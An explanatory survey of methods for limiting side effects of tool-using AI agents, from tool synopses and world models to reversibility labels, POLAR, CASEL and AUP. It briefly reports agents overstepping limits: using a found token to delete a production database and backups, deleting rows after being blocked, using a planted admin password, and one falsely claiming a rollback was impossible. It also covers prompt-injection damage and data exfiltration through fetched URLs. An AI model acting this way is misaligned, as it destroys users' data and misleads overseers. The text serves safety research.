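Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, used it to find every point at which a tool's code could write a file or contact the network. They call the resulting short summary a synopsis. In one test, the tool's description mentioned only writing text to a file, but the synopsis showed that it also sent data over the network. The researchers had added this hidden transmission to imitate a recent data leak.

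The analysis runs before any agent uses the tool, so it adds almost no overhead to each call. However, it describes all possible calls together. It can show that a tool writes files but not where, because the model supplies the location only when it calls the tool. A cautious policy then has to block harmless writes along with harmful ones.

Adam and colleagues tested three programming scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. A policy based on the synopsis alone blocked all three harmful versions and one of the harmless ones. With added checks on the actual file or network address during the call, the system handled all six correctly. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The added checks also require the tool's developers to change its code.

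The analysis also does not follow a call into shell commands, databases or web services. A tool that deletes buckets mostly sends a request to a web service, so its synopsis would list a network write whether the bucket was empty or full. A synopsis is more useful for an impact penalty when it lists no effects. For example, one of the tools Adam and colleagues examined only writes a plan for the model to read. The world outside the conversation is the same with or without the call, so the penalty is zero.

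### Asking a language model

A language model can make a prediction for any tool, even one that offers no copy, dry run or source code. ToolEmu, an early system from 2024, gave a language model a tool's description and an agent's call and had it write a reply that the tool might have given. Researchers could then test agents with dangerous tools without building the tools. The replies had to be plausible for these tests, but they didn't have to be true of any particular company's files.

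Such simulators can also contradict themselves, for instance by listing a file that the agent deleted earlier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoControl Arena*, call this "logic hallucination". Their system keeps the facts in ordinary code and uses the language model only for the parts that code can't easily supply.

More recent work calls these predictors world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's current action. It covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and desktop computers. On a website, the action is a click or typed text, and the model generates a text description of the page that would appear next. Each prediction requires at least one more call to a language model.

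Accuracy depends heavily on training and on the environment. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that a model made 18.9 percent of its predictions correctly on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, before training and 73.8 percent after. The paper scored these predictions with the same measure used in training, which may inflate the trained model's score. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that trained models reached 99 percent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with a small set of rules. They reached only 49 percent on StableToolBench, which tests the use of many software tools, each with its own rules. The StableToolBench figure is an F1 score, which counts both missing and invented content as errors.

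### The reply and the state

These scores measure how well a model predicts what the agent will see next. Some of the papers call this the "next state", but much of what a tool call changes never appears in the tool's reply. When the agent deletes the bucket, the storage service returns a message that the deletion succeeded. A model can predict that message correctly without predicting any of the damage to the website.

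Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, studied this difference in ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and technical problems. Their test system has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which start automatically when certain data change. In one example, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee. The employee now has more than three items, so one workflow lowers the employee's security clearance. A second workflow then takes away any equipment that requires the old clearance. The agent learns only that the assignment succeeded.

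Many of a tool call's effects can be hidden. In another example, a single update produced 88 entries in the system's audit log, across four tables. When Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and other models to predict such entries, the models were less than 30 percent accurate and almost never predicted the complete set of changes correctly. The models usually listed too few changes, so a penalty based on their predictions would tend to be too low, especially for calls that set off long chains of workflows.

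*Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the problem comes from not knowing the rules. It uses CascadeBench, a test built on invented company databases so models couldn't rely on tables they had seen in training. The score is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of changes in either the prediction or the record. If three fields change and a model predicts two of them plus one that stays the same, it scores 2/4, or 50 percent. Each model worked without the rules, with a way to look them up, or with the relevant rules in its prompt.

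| Model | No rules | Looks up rules | Receives rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 32.1 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 32.0 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4 | 31.2 | 41.4 |

Looking up the rules roughly tripled the scores, but GPT-5 scored less than half even when it had every relevant rule. Training on past changes helped much less when the company was unfamiliar. A trained version of Gemma 4 scored 91.6 percent on data like its training data but about 41 percent on CascadeBench, even with the rules in its prompt. Stronger models are now available and may do better.

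Predicting what happens if the agent does nothing may not be any easier. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, reports that in text games, language models had particular difficulty with changes caused by the environment rather than the player. An inaction baseline is made up of such changes. To predict the baseline for the bucket, the model would have to know that the accounting program is about to save new invoices there.

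### Looking before predicting

The lookup method works because reading a system is usually much safer than changing it. Li and colleagues use the method in a simulator that can query the live system up to six times before each prediction, searching files, databases and logs but not changing them. When the predicted reply is a long document with a small edit, the simulator runs a short program to make the edit, so the language model doesn't have to retype the document.

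A simulator can use each answer to choose its next query. In the bucket example, it might learn from an access log that something downloaded pictures yesterday, then identify the website with a second query and find the pages that display the pictures with a third. Li and colleagues prove that this can take far fewer queries than choosing them all in advance. Suppose the relevant fact is three lookups away and each lookup leads to one of ten possible next items. A simulator that chooses its queries one at a time needs at most four. To be reliable, one that chooses them all in advance needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible paths, which is 1,000.

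In a test of the simulator, an agent imagined up to 16 ways of doing a task, chose the most promising and carried it out. On τ-bench's retail tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 89.5 percent of the time with this simulator and 19.3 percent with one that made each prediction in a single step. This is good evidence that the predictions help an agent choose a plan, but weaker evidence about side effects, because the simulator still predicts replies. To calculate a penalty, a designer would have to ask it for a list of changes instead.

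To use this method, the agent also needs permission to read the relevant records. If it can't open the access log, it has to guess. A language model given only the request and the tool's description would probably predict that the bucket deletion succeeds. It might add that other systems could depend on the bucket, but it could give the same warning about any bucket.

### Rare and destructive effects

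A predictor can have a high average score and still make the mistakes that matter most for safety. If 5 calls in 100 are destructive, a predictor that labels every call harmless is 95 percent accurate but misses all five. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that simple language model simulators handle rare but serious failures poorly, and they propose a simulator that puts special emphasis on risk.

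*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among seven models tested as predictors of safety violations. Some had fairly high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. Several were also noticeably worse at finding risks beyond the current action, so they would have difficulty with a scheduled deletion or a bucket whose absence matters only at midnight.

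Recognizing a danger in general is much easier than recognizing it in a particular run. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tested this with 328 cases. Models passed more than 98 percent of the general questions about risks. They passed 60 to 88 percent when they had to identify the risk in a specific sequence of actions, and only 5 to 26 percent when they had to avoid it while doing the task themselves.

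Zhao and colleagues also tested whether predictions make agents safer. Before each action, a guard program asked a world model about the consequences and blocked the action if the predicted risk was too high. On office tasks, this used 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as running the agent alone. The researchers then replaced the predictions with altered versions, or with the result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. These are the scores for Qwen3.5-27B, out of 100:

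| What the guard used | Following safety rules | Completing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The model's prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| The same risk verdict with an unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| The opposite of the prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| The result of running the action in a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent followed the rules best when the predictions were reversed, probably because it got so little done that it had few chances to break them. A higher safety score is therefore weak evidence that the predictions were accurate or that the agent used them well.

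Running the action in a copy did no better than the model's own prediction. Each test covered a single action, and the agent could still break a rule later. Inaction rollouts have a similar gap, since they would count the invoices lost at midnight but not the damage if the agent reads that the deletion succeeded and then deletes the backup.

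## Reversibility labels as a substitute for reachability

Even when a designer can predict what a tool call will do, relative reachability requires checking every state the agent could reach afterwards, and a company's systems have far too many states to list. Developers of tool-using agents therefore tend to check instead, before each call, whether anyone could undo it.

A yes-or-no reversibility label amounts to undiscounted unreachability, with a penalty of 0 if the agent can get back to the baseline and 1 if it can't. But unreachability counts only repairs the agent itself could make, while a label often also counts repairs by an administrator or a cloud provider.

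Labels also ignore the magnitude of an effect, the same flaw that the Box environment exposed. Without backups, deleting an old log gets the same label as deleting the customer archive. A penalty that counts irreversible calls can even encourage larger deletions, because an agent makes a hundred such calls if it deletes a hundred files one at a time but only one if it uses a wildcard command.

### Reversibility learned from experience

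Reinforcement learning researchers tried to train agents to recognize reversible actions before anyone attached reversibility labels to tools. *POLAR* cites Grinsztajn and colleagues' *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) as a forerunner. Their method trains a network to estimate which of two observations comes first. In recordings of a room, vases go from intact to broken but never the reverse, so the network can always tell the order, which suggests that the change is irreversible. If the order is hard to tell, as when an agent walks back and forth past a table, the change is probably reversible.

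This method needs no human labels, but the recordings have to include some broken vases. It can also mistake an action that people never reverse for one that they can't. If help desk staff archive tickets and never restore them, archiving looks irreversible even though one click would undo it.

### Hints attached to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to tools. Since March 2025, it has let developers attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, which Model Context Protocol (2026) describes as a basic vocabulary for risk.

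| Hint | Question | Default if the developer gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| Destructive | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes |

The most common use of reversibility labels is to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A program might run a read-only tool immediately but show a warning before running a destructive one.

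"Destructive" does not mean "irreversible". Overwriting a document is destructive, but a version history makes it easy to undo. Posting a message only adds something, but it can't be fully undone once people have read it.

The hints are also only as reliable as whoever wrote them, since a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* tells programmers never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server.

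*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry and found that 26.0 percent had no hints. A hint that is present may not reflect a deliberate choice. In 52.8 percent of the tools, the developer had marked the tool read-only but also filled in the destructive hint, which has no meaning for read-only tools. Without the registry's largest publisher, that share falls to 26.0 percent.

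If the hints are wrong or missing, the server rarely provides a second check. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that about 90 percent of destructive MCP tools have no confirmation step on the server. Destructive tools are also hard to find automatically. In a sample of 40 code repositories, the paper's own program flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools that human reviewers identified.

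### From two labels to five

More detailed schemes distinguish undoing an action exactly from compensating for its effects. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes, and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five.

| What can happen after the call | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing needs undoing | Idempotent | R0 |
| The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Reversible | R1 |
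| A further action makes up for the change at a limited cost | Compensable | R2 |
| Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Irreversible, if the cost is prohibitive | R3 |
| Nothing can reverse or make up for it | Irreversible | R4 |

Booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee is compensable. An unreachability penalty has no such intermediate category unless the designer gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the baseline.

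The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues treat sending an email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended disclosure to outsiders in R4, even if the agent can delete the stored message. The label therefore depends on whether the state representation includes what other people know.

Zhai and colleagues focus mainly on users who change their minds while an agent is working. They define a task's reversibility ratio ρ as the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If an agent has three tools for reading and one for paying bills, ρ is 0.75, regardless of how large the payments can be. They conclude that, on average, a run of n steps will contain at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. But this assumes the agent uses its tools about equally often, and an agent might never use its payment tool.

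They propose that the agent return to the point just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new request, then continue from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. Their rules can also class the same tool differently depending on its arguments. But a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, doesn't automatically count as harmless, because it can call functions that change data.

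They applied the classes to 536 MCP tools. For 481 of these, they could compare their class with the one implied by the tool's hints, and the two differed for 118. The hints implied a safer class for 33 of those, including ten tools that appeared read-only but that they had placed in R4.

These disagreements don't show that the hints were wrong, because the researchers' labels are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original labels and 67 were higher.

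### One statement, several databases

Kaya and colleagues' experiments with database agents show why a label on a tool isn't enough. Their agents ran every statement through the same tool, whether it read one row or deleted a table. A single label for that tool would be either too strict for reading or too lenient for deleting.

Labelling each statement would help, but what an operator can recover also depends on the database program. Kaya and colleagues counted the trials in which protected rows disappeared, then used the recovery features each program provides by default. These are the results for five of the nine programs, including losses of backup copies.

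| Program | Loss before recovery | Loss after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 of 432 trials | 0 of 432 |
| ClickHouse | 68 of 432 | 17 of 431 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 of 432 | 59 of 432 |
| MySQL | 66 of 432 | 66 of 432 |
| SQLite | 67 of 432 | 67 of 432 |

Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before it empties or drops (removes) a table. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds, after which the drop is irreversible. If the command includes SYNC, ClickHouse doesn't keep the table at all. The researchers tried the recovery seconds after each mistake, sooner than most people would notice one.

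On PostgreSQL and SQLite, an agent can drop a table inside a transaction and then roll back the transaction to get the table back. On MySQL, the drop takes effect immediately, and a rollback does not restore the table.

Having a backup beforehand mattered even more. In a separate experiment without a language model, the researchers ran scripted mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Without a backup, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and database system led to permanent loss of protected rows. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, none did. The backups were ideal, made just before the mistakes with no legitimate work in between. The setup also removed a MySQL log that might have allowed some recovery on a real server.

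A successful restore can still leave some effects of a mistake in place. On MySQL and MariaDB, one scripted mistake created an administrator account that remained after the researchers restored the data. If the state representation covers only rows, that mistake looks fully reversed.

Permissions affect both what an agent can destroy and what it can restore. When PostgreSQL or MySQL blocked an agent from emptying or dropping a table, the agent sometimes deleted rows from it instead (6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL). Kaya and colleagues recount an April 2026 incident in which a coding agent at PocketOS found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a production database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own copies, which the agent couldn't reach.

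An agent can be wrong about whether an action is reversible, so its opinion is not a safe substitute for checking. In July 2025, according to the founder of SaaStr, an agent from the software company Replit deleted his production database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

### Undoing a change after later work

Recovery also becomes harder when other people keep working. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file and then simulated a colleague's later edit to another paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but also erased the colleague's work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

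The saved copy is the starting state, while the inaction baseline also contains the colleague's paragraph. An undo that perfectly restores the starting state can therefore cause a side effect, in this case deleting that paragraph.

Even closing a browser tab can be hard to label as reversible or irreversible. In the researchers' tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

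### POLAR's search for a way back

The POLAR system comes closer to calculating reachability. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of tool calls that would undo or make up for the change. It relies on relations between tools that a person wrote down in advance.

| Relation | Meaning | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes this one | w |
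| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool undoes it but leaves a cost, such as a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| External side effect | The tool affects someone outside the system | 0 |

w is the author's confidence in the relation, and "loss" is the author's rating of the remaining harm, from 0 to 1. For example, a compensating step with a w of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855.

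The software works backwards from the agent's most recent call, looking up a way to undo each call and checking any conditions against the current database. The score of the whole sequence is the lowest score of any step. The software refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

Taking the lowest score lets a single irreversible step rule out a plan, but it ignores the number of steps. If each of three steps has an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all three work is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. That would be below the threshold, but the plan passes because its lowest score is 0.9. The score also doesn't increase with the amount at stake. POLAR adds up the losses along each path only to choose among paths that have already passed.

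The software uses hand-written relations to find a plausible route back. It doesn't try out the recovery, simulate the full state after the call, or estimate the probability of getting back.

*POLAR* compares this search with a language model's judgement. An older prompt in the paper has the model answer with one word, "reversible" or "irreversible", but the published results use a critic that calls GPT-4o-mini twice before each change. The average task rewards for the six agent models tested are as follows.

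| Tasks | No check | Language model critic | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.413 | 0.408 | 0.466 |
| Retail | 0.228 | 0.209 | 0.131 |
| Telecom | 0.101 | 0.122 | 0.100 |

POLAR beat the critic with all six models on airline tasks, but with only one model each on retail and telecom tasks. In retail, it often blocked returns and exchanges because they have external side effects. Customers may well have asked for these, so this is the omelette problem again. A fixed threshold, unlike an impact penalty, doesn't let a large task reward outweigh an irreversible change.

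Even the airline result is weak evidence for the search itself. The airline tools include no exact inverses, so the software refused nearly every change when it was restricted to that relation. The tested model, Qwen3-8B, still gained 0.087 in reward, compared with 0.080 under the full system in a similar test. A small agent that makes many mistakes may benefit from almost any refusal. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

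### Adding consequences to the label

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reversibility label but uses it to decide which checks are possible. The system can test a reversible edit in a sandbox and ask a person to approve an irreversible action. It decides how much checking is worthwhile based on the chance that the action is wrong and a consequence score between 0 and 1. The score combines a fixed severity for the tool with a factor for scale, such as the number of records or the amount of money.

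CASEL chooses the check with the lowest total of expected remaining harm and cost. Suppose three actions each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong. With the paper's assumptions about how well the checks work and what they cost in computing, and leaving out the small cost of involving a person, the totals would be:

| Action | Consequence | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
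| Search | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.024 | – | – |
| Edit a private file | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.044 | – |
| Transfer money | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | 0.051 |

The search runs directly, the edit runs in a sandbox, and the transfer is referred to a person. A check based only on uncertainty would treat all three alike.

In a simulation, serious failures occurred in 7.02 percent of tasks with CASEL, compared with 14.75 percent when the system ranked actions by uncertainty alone. A simpler rule that ranked actions by probability times consequence had a slightly lower failure rate, 5.82 percent, but sent 12.6 percent of actions to a person, compared with 8.7 percent for CASEL.

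Without the reversibility classes, CASEL's rate rose to 15.53 percent. Much of the increase comes from losing the stronger checks, because that version could only verify actions. In the simulator, verification is assumed to leave 42 percent of errors, a sandbox 15 percent and human approval 4 percent. The simulator also gives nearly every irreversible action a high consequence score, so its results don't show how CASEL would handle trivial irreversible actions, for which a bare label is most misleading.

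### Measuring the size of the damage

The Blast Radius Score from *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* measures the damage after an attack on an agent, for example through instructions hidden in a document. It has four components: how sensitive the affected resource is, what the action did to it, how far the effects spread and how much recovery costs. Recovery cost is a graded form of reversibility, and the other three add information that a yes-or-no reversibility label leaves out.

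In the 80-scenario pilot, two agents had the same attack success rate of 20 percent, but their Blast Radius Scores differed by a factor of 89. Counting successful attacks would have ranked them as equally safe. The exact factor depends on how the designers scaled and combined the components, so an independent judge might not consider the damage 89 times as bad.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) estimates damage before an agent repairs a computer service, using

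B(a) = Σₛ w(s) · p(s|a)

The sum covers the target service and every service within three links of it. The weight w(s) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s|a) is the fraction of a simulated period during which action a makes that service much slower or less reliable. If a repair disrupts a shop with weight 0.8 for half the period and a reporting tool with weight 0.1 for all of it, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5.

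This resembles the general value-difference formula, with each service as a source of value, so disrupting more services raises the score. But traffic is a rough guide to importance, since a payroll service may get few requests and still matter a great deal on payday. The system then sorts the scores into low, medium and high, using past incidents to set the boundaries. Two disasters of very different sizes can therefore both be labelled "high", so the original problem of ignoring magnitude partly returns.

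### Options the agent gains

Like unreachability, these labels and scores mostly record what an action destroys or makes harder to recover, and they capture little about new abilities the agent gains. Reading an administrator's password changes no data, so a label would normally mark it as harmless. In Kaya and colleagues' main trials with restricted permissions, agents saw a planted administrator password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24. AUP penalizes absolute changes, so it could count the new access as a gain if the state representation included what the agent had learned.

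Waghmare and Sufi cover part of this gap with special rules. They put changes to access rights and credentials in R3 even when they are easy to reverse. Once an agent has read any data, they also treat every later call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of 29 successful attacks, their system would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule requiring approval before every write. It would have required only nine more approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. The other 11 attacks all involved fetching web pages, which looks like reading but can send data out in the address.

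## Estimating auxiliary values: random goals, future tasks and empowerment

AUP can detect abilities that an agent gains as well as those it loses, but it needs the Q-values of its auxiliary goals. The tables used in the gridworlds would be far too large for a real server, so a designer has to estimate the values. Researchers have done this with neural networks, first in a large computer game and later from the records of language model agents.

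### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states based on Conway's Game of Life. Each square of a grid is alive or dead and changes according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. In the "append" tasks it earns reward for gray cells in marked areas, and in the "prune" task it earns reward for removing red cells.

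The levels also contain green patterns, which the reward ignores, and damage to them counts as the side effect. The side-effect score, which the agent never receives, measures how much the green cells differ from those in a run of the same level for the same number of steps without the agent's influence. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

In SafeLife, an agent would need far too much experience to learn Q-values for the random goals used in the gridworlds, because nearby states would have unrelated rewards. The researchers needed a goal that was still arbitrary but regular enough for a network to learn, and they made one as follows:

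1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps while the program saves what appears on the screen.
2. A network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each saved screen into a single number, from which it can roughly redraw the screen. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spends one million steps learning to make the number as high as possible, which produces a Q-function for the auxiliary reward.
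4. The researchers freeze that Q-function and train a new agent on the task for 3.9 million steps, subtracting λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| from its reward at every step. They raise λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent learns the task before the penalty becomes heavy.

They compared this agent with one that had no penalty and with a "naive" agent, which lost reward for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level. In the table, 100 percent means as many side effects as the agent with no penalty caused.

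| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP, compared with no penalty | Naive agent, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | Usually earned no reward at all |

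The naive penalty did well in the first three tasks because little in those levels changes unless the agent changes it. In append-spawn, new yellow cells keep appearing at random. The naive penalty covers those too, and the agent wandered erratically. A tool-using agent's private folder is similar to a static level, so counting changed files might prevent damage there as well as AUP would. On a server that other people use, the count would have the same problem as the naive penalty in append-spawn, because it would include other people's changes.

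AUP also interfered less with the work, because it charges little for changes the agent can reverse. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on the charge. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, then for any reward between 0 and 1 the attainable values of the two states differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

The SafeLife agents used a discount factor of 0.97. With k = 2, the difference is at most 1.97, while the largest difference between any two states is about 33. An agent therefore incurs a small penalty for moving a crate if it could soon move it back, whereas the naive agent incurs the full penalty until the crate is back in place.

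The percentages in the table are rough. In a second experiment on append-still-easy, the same settings produced just over half as many side effects as the agent with no penalty, rather than 28 percent as many. Results also varied with the levels the program generated. The agents in the main comparison played the same eight levels in training and testing, and side effects tended to increase when the researchers trained on more levels. An agent that handles a different company's files every day would be closer to the harder case of training on many levels.

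### One random goal or several

The gridworld version of AUP needed about five auxiliary goals, so the researchers expected more goals to help. They tried one, two, four and eight. One goal worked well, but four and eight worked poorly. They attribute the success of a single goal to the fact that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the loss. They had no explanation for the poor results with four and eight.

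This finding is only weak evidence about whether a varied set of goals would help. The encoder in that test apparently still produced only one number, in which case the extra goals could have differed only in scale. The test would then have compared one estimate of a value with several separate estimates of much the same value.

The source of the random goal made a bigger difference. Another version had no autoencoder and used a random weighted sum of the pixels as the goal. In append-spawn, this version removed 48 percent of the side effects and earned as much reward as the standard version, but in prune-still-easy it removed no side effects.

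### Rewards for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method uses goals that someone might plausibly request, each of which is to reach one particular state after the current task ends. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define the extra reward as

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, which they set equal for all goal states. Vᵢ(s) is the discounted reachability of the goal, E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps from s to the goal. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter, and they chose the highest value at which the agent still finished its current task.

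This reward alone leads to interference in Sushi, so the researchers added a baseline filter. It imagines two agents attempting the future task, one from the actual state and one from the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The reward arrives only when both have reached the goal, so whichever gets there first has to wait:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(N, N′) ]

N′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs to reach the goal from the baseline state s′. Suppose γ is 0.9, the actual agent needs two steps and the reference agent needs five. The value is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and it would be no higher if the actual agent were already at the goal. If the customer eats the sushi in the baseline, the reference agent never reaches any goal that involves the sushi. The value of those goals is 0 whatever the actual agent does, so it gains nothing by interfering.

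Calculating Vᵢ exactly requires the distance to every possible goal, so the experiments also used a universal value function approximator, a single network that takes a state and a goal and estimates the value for that pair. The network turned the state and the goal into five numbers each and combined them. At every step it was trained on ten goals drawn from a stored set of 100 states the agent had visited.

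They tested both versions in a room with a vase on the shortest path, in the Box room, and in two larger rooms where the agent collects coins and can push boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Vase on path | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
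| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the reversibility reward failed in the coin rooms for the same reason as in Box. The exact method avoided every side effect but couldn't handle the three-coin room. The network could, and it prevented about two thirds of the side effects there. That rate is reasonable in a gridworld but would be too low for protecting a customer archive.

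### Finding goals for a tool-using agent

The SafeLife procedure begins with 100,000 random actions, and Turner and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't prevent damaging mistakes during training. A live server can't be reset like a game, so the designer would have to run this stage in a copy or a simulator, and the resulting values would be no more accurate than that copy or simulator.

A random goal may also be unrelated to what people value. In SafeLife, the screen shows the green patterns, so a number that summarizes the screen might depend on them. A terminal, however, shows only the output of recent commands. Suppose the random goal were roughly "have as many digits on the screen as possible". An agent can print digits just as well after deleting the customer archive, so the Q-value would stay the same and the agent would receive no penalty for the deletion. A summary of the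 stored files would be a better starting point than the screen, but much of the variation in those files comes from timestamps and logs.

Future tasks fit tool-using agents better, because people state their requests in words. A designer could list requests that a user might make next week, such as sending the March invoice again or finding a customer's old address. The designer could train a critic, a network that takes the current state and a request and predicts whether the agent would succeed. Suppose the critic predicts a success rate of 0.9 for each of five requests. If deleting the archive makes two of them impossible, the average falls to 0.54, and the penalty before weighting is 0.36.

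The critic would need to learn from attempts made both before and after damage. If every training run started with the archive intact, the critic's predictions for situations where the archive is gone would be unreliable.

The critic would also predict how well a particular agent does, while the original formulas assume the best possible behaviour. An agent that succeeds at only 5 percent of requests could therefore delete the archive for a penalty of at most 0.05, even if a better agent, or the user, would have needed the archive every day.

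Finally, errors in the estimates don't average out. Suppose the critic's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even when a tool call changes nothing, the predictions for acting and for waiting will differ by about 0.11 on average. Adding more requests doesn't reduce this figure, because the penalty uses absolute values, which can't cancel. Waiting incurs no penalty, since the formula compares it with itself, so a noisy critic discourages every other action. Much of the error would cancel if both predictions had the same error, which is likely when the two states are similar.

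### Empowerment

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) measures an agent's abilities without listing any goals. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions influence what happens later, measured in bits. An agent that chooses equally often among four links has an empowerment of 2 bits if each link leads to a different page, and 0 bits if all four lead to the same error page.

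Their version, called effective empowerment, is the average over the states the agent visits of

I(a; s\* | s) = E[ log₂ ( P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\* | s) ) ]

Here s\* is a state some random number of steps in the future, with nearer steps more likely. The fraction compares the probability of that state given the current state and the agent's action with its probability given only the current state. If knowing the action makes the future much easier to predict, the action has a lot of influence.

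Effective empowerment depends on how the agent actually chooses its actions, while the classical definition takes the maximum over all the ways it could choose them. This difference matters for building a penalty, because an agent that always makes the same choice in a given state has an effective empowerment of 0 there, however many other choices were open to it. The experimenters gave their agents many different goals, which made the agents' choices vary.

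One can estimate these probabilities in a small game by counting. That fails with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe one state but count as two. Song and colleagues built an estimator called EELMA that works from records of finished runs:

1. A pretrained language model, slightly adjusted during training, turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
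2. One network learns to pick out the observation that really came later in a run from a set of observations taken from other runs. It makes this choice once with the agent's action and once without it.
3. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores for the real future, which shows how much the action helped.

EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with exact values obtained by counting in a text version of a 5-by-5 gridworld and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. When another model had reworded the gridworld observations, counting gave a typical error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA. In WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing browsing agents, EELMA added about 5 percent to the cost of collecting the runs.

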